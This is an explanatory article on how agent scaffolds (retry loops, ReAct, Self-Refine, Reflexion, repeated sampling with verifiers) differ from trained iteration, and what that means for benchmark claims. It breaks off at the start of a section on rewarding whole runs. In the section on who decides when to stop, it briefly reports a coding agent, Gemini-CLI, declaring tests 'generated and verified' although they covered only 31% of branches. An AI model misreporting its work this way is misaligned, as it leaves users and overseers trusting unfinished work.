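# Prompted scaffolding and trained iteration in language models, and what the difference means for capability claims

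## Model, scaffold and training: what is being distinguished

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text. Chatbots made these models familiar as systems that answer a question in one go. Many of the products that companies now build on them for programming, research or office work run in a loop instead. The model writes something, a computer acts on it, and the model gets the result and writes again, for dozens or hundreds of rounds. Much of what these products achieve comes from trying something, checking it and trying again.

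That repetition can come from code and instructions that programmers put around the model to demand another attempt, or from training the model until it makes another attempt without being asked. The two can look identical from outside, and a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, yields one score in either case. People then quote the score as a fact about the model. Whether that is justified depends on which parts of the work the model did, and settling that question requires fairly exact terms for the parts.

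### How a model produces text

Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The model's neural network computes the probability of each possible next token from the input text and its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Initial training adjusts the weights until the network predicts the next token well across very large collections of text. To write an answer, a small program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end. The text given to the network at each step is its context. The context has a maximum length and must contain all the information the model uses for the task, apart from what is stored in the weights.

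In post-training, the developer trains the model further after its initial training, either on examples to imitate or by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training raises the probability of the ones that score well. According to the International AI Safety Report, as relayed by heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability come increasingly from this stage. Post-training changes the model's weights. A prompt, meaning text that a user or programmer puts into the context, does not change them, so the model is exactly what it was before once the prompt is deleted. Prompted and trained iteration therefore differ in whether the weights were changed to produce the iteration.

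Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts openly available models, says that a model on its own has "no memory between calls, and no loop". This is right, except that generating text is itself a loop, in which each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. That loop adds no outside information, such as tool results, new instructions or feedback on whether the answer is correct.

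To get those, the model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a terminal command. The model cannot run the command, so code around it recognises the request, runs the command, adds the output to the context and calls the model again. This cycle repeats until something ends it. The code, prompts, tools and memory rules around the model are the scaffold, and a model together with a scaffold is an agent. A trajectory is the full record of one run, with its inputs, reasoning, tool calls and final answer.

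The terms "scaffold" and "harness" have no settled meanings. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for what the model works from (instructions, tool descriptions, output format) and "harness" for the code that runs the cycle, but notes that several products use "harness" for everything except the model. That broad sense is the useful one for separating what the weights contribute from what everything else contributes, and under it "scaffold" and "harness" mean the same thing.

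### The scaffold as three procedures

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, give a definition precise enough to reason with. A scaffold $h$ consists of three procedures, $C_h$, $U_h$ and $T_h$, which together run a model $m$ on a task $x$. The run has a state $s_t$ at each step $t$: the history so far, the files, any plan, the condition of the environment and the remaining budget. As long as $T_h(s_t) = 0$, the scaffold goes through the same cycle again. It begins by building the context $c_t$ out of the state, and so settles what the model sees:

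$$c_t = C_h(s_t).$$

The model answers with an output $a_t$, drawn from its distribution $\pi_m$ over possible responses to that context:

$$a_t \sim \pi_m(\cdot \mid c_t).$$

Then $U_h$ carries the output out, collects the observation $o_t$ (an error message, say) and updates the state:

$$(s_{t+1}, o_t) \sim U_h(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t; x).$$

$T_h$ looks at the new state and decides whether the run stops there. The agent is the pair $(m, h)$.

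The model appears in only one of these expressions, and it receives $c_t$, never $s_t$. If $C_h$ drops an error message from the context, the model can get it back only by causing the error again. The scaffold may also include more than ordinary code, because $U_h$ may call the model, for example to summarise a history that has grown too long. The scaffold still controls whether a summary is written, even though the model writes it.

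Other papers divide the agent into more parts. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, also describes the agent as a model and a harness, but splits the harness into six components, including a control loop that contains the stopping criteria and retries. *Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* adds a third source of performance, the "world", meaning the tools and outside information available to the agent. In the three-procedure definition, the world is accessed through $U_h$, so anyone comparing two scaffolds has to keep it the same for both.

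### Where the repetition can sit

The definition leaves open who or what decides that there will be a second attempt. A person or a training process can specify this in any of three places.

One is code outside the model. The scaffold can resend a failed request by itself, or keep running until a check succeeds. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls systems "workflows" if predefined code paths direct the model and its tools, and "agents" only if the model directs its own process. (In the broader usage above, both are agents.) Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) showed how much of the work such code can take over in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, an audit of their own benchmark. The task is to collect trade records, page by page, from a mock data service that returns errors and sends duplicates. In the original scaffold, code retried the failed requests,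 turned the pages, removed the duplicates and submitted the result. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, both averaged 97.5 points out of 100, while a script with no language model scored 96.8.

The auditors then left all those decisions to the model and graded the submitted records against the true ones. Eight models that had tied under the old set-up now scored between 0.000 and 0.974 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both changes were necessary, since every model tied under the old scaffold with either scoring method. The weakest models may have scored zero because they failed to write out the cleaned records, not because they failed at deciding when to retry. Still, the original 97.5 carried almost no information about Kimi or Claude.

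The repetition can also come from text the model itself writes. *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes step-by-step reasoning as the model writing intermediate tokens, which return to its context and shape its later predictions. A line such as "that gives 14, which cannot be right" changes the probabilities of all the tokens after it. The same happens across tool calls, when a model reads a result and issues another command. The scaffold executes that command like any other, but has no rule that required it.

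Finally, a network can repeat part of its own computation before it produces any text. *One Model to Loop Them All* (2026) describes these looped models as three blocks of layers. An input block turns the text into an internal representation, a middle block refines a hidden state (the numbers that pass between layers) by running $k$ times with the same weights, and an output block turns the final state into probabilities. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) contrasts this with written reasoning, where every extra step of computation has to pass through words. The repetitions don't appear in any trajectory, but researchers with access to the hidden states can follow them. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) did so for eight models and found that most of them fix the next token in an early iteration. The number of loops can still be set from outside the network,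 because whoever runs the model can choose $k$ if the developer trained it over a range of loop counts.

### Fixed weights, then a fixed scaffold

The basic test for separating the effects of the weights and the scaffold is to hold the weights fixed and vary the scaffold, then hold the scaffold fixed and vary the weights. Wang and colleagues used this pattern to test five models with downloadable weights under five harnesses on 107 tasks, three times each, for a total of 8,025 runs.

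In their results on questions about patient histories too long to fit into a single context, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.36 under a harness called ZeroClaw and 0.80 under Claude Code. The weights were the same, so the difference came from the harness, at least for this model. Under ZeroClaw, Gemma4-26B scored 0.49 and Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.67, both higher than GPT-OSS-120B. Under Claude Code, Gemma scored 0.78, so its lead over GPT-OSS disappeared. Even a comparison between models, such as "Gemma is better than GPT-OSS at this", therefore depends on the harness. A later section discusses how to divide the variation in such scores between model and harness.

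The test is less precise than it looks, because each swap changes several things at once. Swapping one released harness for another changes the prompts, tool formats, retry rules and stopping rules. Wang and colleagues found that on most of the long-history and calculation tasks, the harnesses differed mainly in how often a run produced any answer, and rather little in the quality of answers to questions that every harness answered. Swapping Gemma for Qwen changes the size, training text and post-training. Measuring the effect of one component requires changing only that component, for example by comparing two sets of weights that differ only in post-training, or by removing only the instruction to retry.

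### A failing test, repaired twice

Suppose a small program has a function that should average a list of numbers but crashes when the list is empty. The function fails a unit test, which is a few lines of code that call the function and compare its result with the expected one.

In one set-up, the scaffold contains the whole procedure and the model only writes functions. The scaffold prompts the model for a corrected function and runs the test. If the test fails, the scaffold pastes the error message into the context with the words "read the error and try again". It stops when the test passes or after five attempts.

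In the other set-up, the scaffold gives the model a terminal, passes the output back, and ends the run when the model sends a message with no command in it. The prompt is only "fix the average function". The model runs the test, gets the error about division by zero, edits the file and runs the test again. The test passes, and the model reports that it has finished. Developers train models to work this way. In an addendum to the o3 and o4-mini system card, OpenAI (2025) states that it used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks to train codex-1, the model behind its coding agent Codex, to run tests repeatedly until they pass.

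Both trajectories contain a failed test, an edit and a passed test, and both runs get full marks. Without its retry lines, however, the first set-up returns one function and does not correct it if it is wrong, while the second set-up has no such lines to remove. Swapping the models also shows the difference. A model with no training in repair will still make up to five attempts in the first scaffold, because the code forces the retries. In the second, it may well return an untested edit and stop.

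Who decides when to stop matters as much as who decides when to retry. In the first set-up the test result ends the run, while in the second the model decides when to stop and can be wrong. *SCATE* (2026) reports a run in which the coding agent Gemini-CLI was asked to write tests for a component of a widely used Java library. The agent stopped after declaring the tests "generated and verified", although they exercised only 31% of the branches in the code. A scaffold that measured coverage would have made the agent continue, but only because someone had chosen to measure coverage.

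The toy example makes the removal look cleaner than it is in practice. The nearest thing to real data comes from Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. They examined six models on 500 real software issues, all in mini-SWE-agent, a light scaffold that offers a terminal and whose prompt contains one sentence recommending tests of edge cases. With that same sentence in front of it, GPT-5.2 wrote new test files on 2.4% of the issues and MiniMax M2 on 98.6%. The scaffold was nearly constant, so the spread has to come largely from the weights. (GPT-5.2 still solved 71.8% of the issues and MiniMax M2 61.0%; and a model can run the tests a project already has without writing new ones, so the count measures one habit and not iteration as such.)

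Even so, the prompt strongly affected whether the models wrote tests. When it told GPT-5.2 to write a test file, the model began to do so on 93.2% of the issues, and it solved 359 issues, the same number as before. When it told Kimi K2 Thinking not to, the model stopped on 68.0% and solved 304, down from 317, which was not a statistically significant drop. The second prompt both deleted the recommendation to write tests and added a prohibition, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deleting the recommendation. Chen and colleagues also don't attribute the differences to the prompts alone, because some software versions and service routes differed between the runs. But the results suggest that "unasked" is a matter of degree. Training gives a model a tendency to respond to contexts in a certain way, and a sentence in the context can override that tendency.

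The scaffold gives a model the information it needs to recover from errors, but whether the model uses that information depends on its weights. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that adaptation and error recovery are properties of the harness and not of the model, because a model sees only what the harness puts into its context (the $c_t$ defined above) and has no other way to correct itself. The premise is true, but the conclusion goes too far. If two models receive the same error message in the same context, their weights determine whether each responds with a corrected function or just says "done". If the weights played no part in recovery, OpenAI's training of codex-1 would have had nothing to improve, and results on the trade-records benchmark would not have diverged as they did once the models made the decisions.

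### Step-by-step reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting was the first hard case for the distinction, and it predates today's agents. In January 2022, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* showed that models did much better at arithmetic and other multi-step problems when the prompt contained a few worked examples with the intermediate steps written out. The experiments used off-the-shelf models with no further training. Later work got some of the effect without examples, by adding the instruction "Let's think step by step", as *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) recounts. In a technique called self-consistency, outside code sampled several chains of reasoning and picked the answer that most of them agreed on. All of this was prompted iteration, since the models mostly stopped writing out the steps when the examples or the instruction were removed.

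*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now fine-tune models to produce chains of thought, and that a much smaller model can learn a large model's way of reasoning by training on the large model's outputs. A model with such training writes out its steps even when the prompt only states the problem. By the removal test, then, behaviour that was prompted in 2022 is now trained.

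The removal test doesn't establish where the skill came from. The models of 2022 could already reason in steps, or no prompt would have got them to do it, and the paper itself concluded that ordinary prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. "Prompted" and "trained" therefore describe what starts the iteration, since a prompt cannot have supplied the ability and post-training need not have created it. Much of the disagreement about reasoning models is about whether the weights already held the ability, which is a separate question.

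This distinction raises the question of what each kind of iteration adds. When an agent succeeds on its fourth attempt, the loop or the training may have enabled the model to do something it couldn't do before, or may only have made it reliable at something it already managed occasionally. It is also unclear whether the boundary between scaffolding and training is stable. Step-by-step reasoning moved from prompting into training within a few years, and Guo and colleagues describe planning, tool use, verification and recovery as making the same move now.

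Only some claims depend on the distinction between model and scaffold. A company choosing a coding tool can ignore it because the company buys the two together. But somebody who says that this year's models are better than last year's needs to know that the scaffold didn't improve in the meantime, and somebody who says that models can't do a certain task needs to know which scaffolds people have tried. *Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* examines announcements that AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics. In these systems, an agent may break a claim into smaller steps and have a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, verify each one. The paper's audit of the public reports found that they lack information a reader would need to separate the model's contribution from that of the system around it.

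## How a scaffold gets more out of a fixed model

Without changing a model's weights, a scaffold can put different text into its context, call it more often, choose among its outputs, or have other software do part of the work. Researchers developed the basic methods between 2022 and 2024 on models that are now long out of date, and agents still use variations of those methods.

The final answer of a run depends on the task, the prompts, the weights, the random numbers used to choose each token, and any observations $o_t$ from outside. Without observations, the tenth round draws on the same sources as the first. Such a loop can still greatly improve results by changing how often each possible answer comes out. If a model is right in 40% of its attempts and its wrong answers are spread over many alternatives, code that picks the most common answer will nearly always return the right one. But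 without observations, no number of rounds will produce a fact that is missing from the weights, the task and the prompts.

### Acting and observing

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known loop for bringing information in. It is the agent cycle of the previous section, except that the model writes a thought before each command, or action. The thought changes nothing outside the context.

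```
context = worked examples + task
repeat up to N times:
    thought, action = model(context)
    if action is finish(answer): return answer
    observation = environment(action)
    context = context + thought + action + observation
```

The main ReAct experiments used PaLM-540B, a Google model, without changing its weights. On two question-answering benchmarks, the model could search Wikipedia, look up a word on the page, or finish with an answer. Each search returned the first five sentences of a page. These sentences gave the model new information, though their value depended on what it already knew. On FEVER, which tests the checking of factual claims, ReAct scored 60.9%, compared with 56.3% for chain-of-thought prompting without Wikipedia. On HotpotQA, whose questions each draw on two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct scored 27.4% and chain-of-thought 29.4%.

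Yao and colleagues read 200 trajectories to find out why access to an encyclopedia had not helped on HotpotQA. Invented facts or thoughts accounted for 56% of the failures under chain-of-thought and for none under ReAct. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including runs in which the model kept repeating the same thought and action, and another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful. Combining the two methods gave the best results. One combination, which fell back on a vote over several chains of reasoning when ReAct ran out of steps, scored 35.1% on HotpotQA.

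In other tasks the agent can't succeed without observations. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, the agent may have to find a desk lamp in a house that can have more than 50 locations, and it can't work out which desk the lamp is on by reasoning alone. Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with a version that received observations but produced no thoughts. With the best of six prompts, ReAct completed 71% of the games and the version without thoughts completed 45%. The thoughts added no outside information, but they kept the current subgoal in the context, and without them the model lost track of it. ReAct's worst prompt reached only 48%, although the six prompts differed only in which two of three worked examples they included and in what order.

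### Criticising and rewriting

A scaffold can also prompt the model to improve its own output. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) built *Self-Refine* from a single model and three prompts, one to write a draft, one to criticize it and one to rewrite it.

```
draft = model(task)
repeat up to 4 times:
    feedback = model(critique prompt + task + draft)
    if feedback meets the stopping rule: return draft
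    draft = model(rewrite prompt + task + all drafts and feedback so far)
return draft
```

Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine, in which a model criticizes and revises its own draft, on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points. Some of the largest gains are easy to misread. GPT-4's 49.2-point gain on dialogue is the difference between the 74.6% of comparisons in which judges preferred the refined reply and the 25.4% in which they preferred the first draft. On mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, the three models gained 0, 0.2 and 0.2 points. Madaan and colleagues traced this to the criticism step, in which ChatGPT responded to 94% of the solutions with "everything looks good". When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain rose above five points.

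The gains on the other tasks come partly from the critique prompt, which gives the model outside information about what the prompt's author wants. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed this with one of the Self-Refine tasks, writing text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts. The original first prompt did not clearly say that the text had to include all of them, but the feedback step asked the model to find the missing ones. In the original experiment with ChatGPT, refinement raised the share of concepts covered from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement into the first prompt, the first drafts covered 81.8%, and refining them lowered the figure to 75.1%.

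Their main experiment separated the effect of the loop from the effect of the feedback. The scaffold prompted a model to answer a question, review its answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one condition, code compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the loop when they matched, which is how some earlier studies had obtained their gains. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives accuracy in percent on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice common sense (CommonSenseQA) and HotpotQA.

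| Model and benchmark | First answer | Loop stops when the answer is right | Two rounds with no outside signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every gain in the middle column becomes a loss in the last one. The gains in the middle column also don't show much skill at correction. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a random guesser who is told when an answer is wrong, and never repeats it, would fix half of the errors in two tries on average, compared with 57% for GPT-3.5.

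A little algebra shows why the outside signal matters so much. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the first answers, $r$ the share of wrong answers that a review turns into right ones, and $s$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The accuracy after the review is

$$a' = a(1-s) + (1-a)\,r,$$

which exceeds $a$ only if

$$\frac{r}{s} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

GPT-4 started at 95.5% on GSM8K, so a review could raise its accuracy only if the rate of repairing wrong answers, $r$, was more than 21 times the rate of spoiling right ones, $s$. This condition gets harder to meet as the model's initial accuracy rises. If code stops the loop at a correct answer, $s$ is zero and any repair raises accuracy. Specific feedback, such as an error message, also raises $r$ because it shows the model what to repair.

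Self-correction is still possible in principle under this condition. Some answers are easier to check than to find (multiplying two numbers is easier than factoring their product), and a model that judges its answers better than it produces them can improve them by reviewing them. Developers can also train a model to correct itself, as the next section describes. Huang and colleagues' finding applies to models from 2023 that mostly could not tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

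They also tested a popular variant in which several copies of a model criticise one another. Three copies of ChatGPT debated for two rounds, producing nine answers in total, and scored 83.0% on GSM8K, up from 76.7% for a single answer. A plain vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%. The improvement came from having several answers, and voting on them raised accuracy more than debate did.

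*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) adds an evaluator to the critique loop, which scores the trajectory after each trial. If the trial failed, the model writes a note on what went wrong, and the next trial starts with that note in the context. The scaffold keeps only the last few notes.

```
notes = []
repeat up to N trials:
    trajectory = agent(task, notes)
    if evaluator(trajectory) accepts: return trajectory
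    notes = last 3 of (notes + model("what went wrong?", trajectory))
```

On ALFWorld this agent completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 trials. The environment reports when a task is complete, and a hand-written rule triggered a reflection whenever the agent had repeated itself or taken more than 30 actions. Each new trial takes place in the same household, reset to its starting state, so observations the agent noted in earlier trials, such as which cupboards were empty, are still true. Agents that got the same retries without notes stopped improving after six or seven trials. A task counts as solved if any of the 12 trials succeeded, so the result is little evidence of how the agent would do with one chance in an unfamiliar household.

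On HotpotQA, the evaluator used the answer key, and the agent retried only the questions it had got wrong. The middle column of the table shows this condition, and Huang and colleagues name Reflexion as an example of it. The notes also helped, since with the same grading signal, an agent that wrote them scored 8 points higher than one that only kept its last trajectory in the context.

 

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) came fairly close to repeating Huang's experiment on newer models in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The model made five attempts in sequence, and each time it received a summary of the previous attempt but not whether it had succeeded. The last attempt succeeded on 69.3% of the tasks on average, against 68.2% for a single attempt. Opus 4.6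 rose from 69.9% to 73.0%, and GPT-5.4 fell from 75.3% to 73.0%. One task is worth 1.1 points and each figure averages only two runs, so these changes may well be noise. Scores did not collapse as they had in 2023, but the extra attempts helped little. These agents also had an advantage over Huang's models, because they could run commands and read the results within each attempt.

### Many attempts and a verifier

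The simplest way to use extra computation is to run the model independently several times on the same task and keep one result.

```
repeat up to k times:
    answer = model(task)
    if verifier(answer) accepts: return answer
return "no answer"
```

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. It fails with probability $1-p$, and since the attempts are independent, all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The probability that at least one is right, which is called pass@k or coverage, is therefore

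$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p = 0.05$ on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts is right is $1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$.

In practice nobody knows $p$, so evaluators estimate pass@k from $N$ attempts of which $C$ were right. Putting $C/N$ into the formula in place of $p$ gives a figure that is too low on average. The usual estimator instead asks what fraction of all possible groups of $k$ attempts, drawn from the $N$, contain no right answer:

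$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{N-C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

Each such group is a set of $k$ independent attempts, so the probability that it contains no right answer is exactly $(1-p)^k$. The expected fraction of groups with no right answer is therefore also $(1-p)^k$. With one right answer in ten attempts and $k=5$, the estimator gives 0.50 and the naive formula gives 0.41. A benchmark's score is the average of the estimates for its problems.

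Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) used this estimator in *Large Language Monkeys*, still the standard reference on repeated sampling. They drew up to 10,000 attempts per problem on mathematics and programming benchmarks. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, they gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 attempts, each a full run in the same scaffold. The model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt, and with 250 attempts, at least one succeeded on 56% of them. The best single-attempt system of the time, which used stronger models, solved 43%. Repeated sampling could also be cheaper. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for about \$11 in total, while one attempt each with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for \$51.

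These figures also show how misleading a single $p$ can be. If every issue had offered a 15.9% chance per attempt, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. Coverage stopped at 56% because the chance varies enormously between issues and is close to zero for many. The same holds for Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on competitive programming problems. Its coverage rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000, a 300-fold increase, but a uniform chance of 0.02% would have produced 86%. Brown and colleagues found that coverage $c$ often follows

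$$c \approx \exp(a k^{b}),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are negative numbers fitted to the data, so that coverage climbs slowly over several orders of magnitude. The fit is looser than for the known laws of training, and on one benchmark of formal proofs it was poor.

High coverage alone is weak evidence of ability. Brown and colleagues point out that any model that gives every sequence of tokens some probability will reach full coverage with unlimited attempts. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27% to 57% on a set of competition-style mathematics problems after 10,000 attempts, but the scoring looked only at the final answer, so lucky guesses are an obvious worry. Brown and colleagues graded 105 chains of reasoning behind correct answers and found over 90% of them sound, but those came from the much stronger Llama-3-8B-Instruct on easier problems.

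### What verifier errors do

The attempts themselves add no outside information. It enters with the verifier, and an unreliable verifier undoes much of the gain. Take the model with $p=0.05$ again and a verifier that accepts every right answer but also a fraction $f = 0.05$ of wrong ones. In any one attempt, the chance of an accepted right answer is 0.05 and the chance of an accepted wrong one is $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$. The first accepted answer is therefore right with probability

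$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f} = \frac{0.05}{0.0975} \approx 0.51.$$

Within 50 attempts the verifier will accept something 99.4% of the time, so the agent returns a right answer in about 51% of cases and a wrong one in about 48%, even though coverage was 92%. More attempts don't help, because $k$ does not appear in the expression. The verifier still raises the success rate tenfold over a single attempt, but to reach 90% it would have to accept fewer than 0.6% of wrong answers. It has to be even stricter when right answers are rarer. On a harder task with $p = 0.01$, the original verifier would yield a right answer only 17% of the time.

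Real verifiers accept some wrong solutions and reject some correct ones. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same solution. Of the 122 programming contest problems they could check, 35 had tests that rejected at least one supposedly correct solution. A proof checker is much more dependable, but it confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to check that the statement matches the intended claim.

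Many tasks have no such checker, so the scaffold has to choose an answer by other means. Brown and colleagues tried voting and a reward model, a separate network trained to score answers. When the number of attempts on the mathematics problems increased from 100 to 10,000, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best selection method improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Voting cannot select a correct answer that appears in 1% of the attempts if some wrong answer appears in 10%.

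The Terminal-Bench study shows how well newer models can select among their own attempts. The average success rate was 68.2% for one attempt and 72.3% when a model picked the best of its own five independent attempts. Using the benchmark's tests to pick raised it to 82.0%, so the models achieved somewhat less than a third of the gain possible from perfect selection. Wang and colleagues also gave the model the test results after each of five successive attempts, and at least one attempt then succeeded on 87.1% of the tasks. The five-point difference between 82.0% and 87.1% is a rough measure of how much the test results helped as guidance, beyond their use for selection. Both figures depend on access to the tests that determine the score, so they apply to users who already have a reliable test for the finished work.

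### Handing work to exact tools

A scaffold can have the model write a program or query and pass it to an interpreter, solver or database, so the model doesn't have to compute the result itself.

```
program = model(task)
result = interpreter(program)
return model(task + program + result)
```

A calculator puts into the context a result that the model might have got wrong or never reached, even though that result follows from the input and so, strictly speaking, adds no information about the world. The model still has to state the problem correctly, or the calculator will accurately solve the wrong problem.

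How much of a task can move out of the model in this way? Jung and Son (2026) measured it for one game in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* The game is a version of Battleship on an 8×8 grid. The agent has 40 shots to sink ships covering 14 cells, may ask up to 15 questions about where they are, and gets noisy observations. Jung and Son built the scaffold in four layers:

1. Belief tracking keeps 500 possible ship layouts that fit the evidence and fires at the likeliest cell.
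2. Planning simulates the possible shots and questions and picks the one that should narrow down the layouts most.
3. Symbolic reflection monitors how well the predictions turn out and switches to preset tactics when confidence stays low.
4. Model-backed revision uses the same trigger but lets a language model, the small gemma4:e4b, write the change of tactics.

The first three layers contain no language model. For comparison, Jung and Son also let models play without any of the layers. Each version played 54 games.

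| Player | Turns with a model call | Questions per game | Games won (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout alone | 100% | 14.8 | 0.0% (0.0–6.6) |
| gpt-5-nano alone | 100% | 12.4 | 29.6% (19.1–42.8) |
| gpt-5-mini alone | 100% | 14.2 | 77.8% (65.1–86.8) |
| Belief tracking | 0% | 0.0 | 50.0% (37.1–62.9) |
| + planning | 0% | 11.9 | 74.1% (61.1–83.9) |
| + symbolic reflection | 0% | 8.0 | 55.6% (42.4–68.0) |
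| + model-backed revision | 4.3% | 8.9 | 53.7% (40.6–66.3) |

Planning brought the largest gain, 24.1 points, without calling a model. The confidence intervals for the first two layers overlap slightly, because one ends at 62.9 and the other begins at 61.1, although Jung and Son call them non-overlapping. The difference is probably still real. An ordinary test on 27 and 40 wins out of 54 gives a p-value of about 0.01, though it treats repeated games on the same 18 boards as independent.

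It is less clear that planning itself caused the improvement. The model asks no questions in the first layer and about 12 per game in the second, so the second layer also brings in new information. Jung and Son reply that the planner chooses and times its questions well. They may be right, and Llama-4-Scout's results show that asking many questions is not enough, but they did not test a version that asks the same number of questions at random. The drop at the third layer is also hard to attribute to a single change. The win rate fell to 57.4% with the reflection mechanism installed but switched off, and Jung and Son note that this layer also changed the rules for using questions.

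Jung and Son conclude that the model's part is a small residual, which is true of their agent, where the model acted on 4.3% of turns and made no measurable difference to the win rate. But models can contribute more to the game than that, since gpt-5-mini alone won about as often as the best scaffold. Which part looks like the residual depends on the order in which the parts are added. Jung and Son started with code and added a small model last. If they had started with gpt-5-mini and added the planner last, the planner might have looked like the residual.

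### When the scaffold holds the solution

The Battleship scaffold is an extreme case of a common pattern. Someone who understood the game wrote the method for winning it into code, so any model used with the scaffold gets the benefit. A reader who saw only the last row of the table might report that gemma4:e4b wins more than half its games, although the agent did at least as well without the model. The trade-records benchmark in the previous section had the same defect, which was discovered when a script with no model scored 96.8. Other benchmarks can be checked just as easily by replacing the model with a script, or with a model known to be incapable of the task, and measuring how much of the score remains.

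The prompt can also contain the solution, where it is harder to spot. ReAct's prompts for ALFWorld included human-written examples for each of the six types of task, with the goal already broken into subgoals. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed the method's gains to the close similarity between these examples and the test tasks, rather than to the alternation of thoughts and actions or the content of the guidance. Even trivial changes, such as using synonyms in the examples, disrupted performance. This seems to conflict with the results of Yao and colleagues, whose score was 71% with the thoughts and 45% without them. The results are easier to reconcile if the thoughts in the examples worked partly as a template that the model could fill in for a new task of the same type. On that reading, the score shows that PaLM could follow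 a plan for finding and moving household objects, but not whether it could have made one.

Automated searches for better scaffolds raise the same doubt. In harness evolution, a model reads the records of earlier runs and rewrites the scaffold's prompts, tools and code over several rounds. Wang and colleagues ran such a search on 45 Terminal-Bench tasks, chose the best scaffold on 10 others and tested it on the remaining 34. The original and evolved scaffolds both averaged 63.2%. They infer that the search had found shortcuts specific to its tasks. Any such shortcuts can't have helped much, since the single-attempt success rate rose by only about two points even when they searched and tested on the same tasks. The held-out result is stronger evidence that the search found nothing reusable than that it found shortcuts.

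Another case in the same study supports the opposite conclusion. ARC-AGI-3 consists of visual games whose rules the agent must discover by playing, and its score reflects both how far the agent gets and how few actions it needs compared with people. Wang and colleagues let the model revise its memory, skills and tools during play, separately for each game. With the same action budget, the average score over the 25 public games rose from 43.3 to 77.5 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 for GPT-5.6 Terra. By the end, the scaffold contained a lot of knowledge about the particular game, including small programs for comparing frames or marking routes. But the model had written those programs itself, based on what it observed in the game. If a person had supplied them beforehand, the same score would have been much weaker evidence of the model's ability.

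## How training makes a model iterate unasked

In the loops described in the previous section, code or a prompt made the model continue. Training can put the tendency to continue into the weights. If runs that include a check tend to score better than runs that don't, reinforcement learning makes checking more common, even if nobody writes a rule such as "check your answer".

### Imitating good runs

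The simplest method is imitation, usually called supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects successful trajectories from people, a stronger model or the model itself, and trains the model to predict their tokens. After enough examples in which a second edit follows a failed test, the model will tend to write a second edit after a test fails.

The method can teach only what the examples contain. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on training a reasoning model, points out that solutions written by people often omit reflection and checking. Textbook proofs leave out the dead ends, so a model that imitates such proofs gets no practice in backing out of a failed approach.

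Examples teach a model how to format a tool call better than they teach it when to make one. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), which describes the training of a 35-billion-parameter agent, uses imitation to teach the format and basic tool use. It then uses reinforcement learning to teach the model when to call a tool, how to recover from an error and when the task is complete. Whether these decisions were good often becomes clear only many steps later, so the training has to score the whole run.

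### Rewarding whole runs

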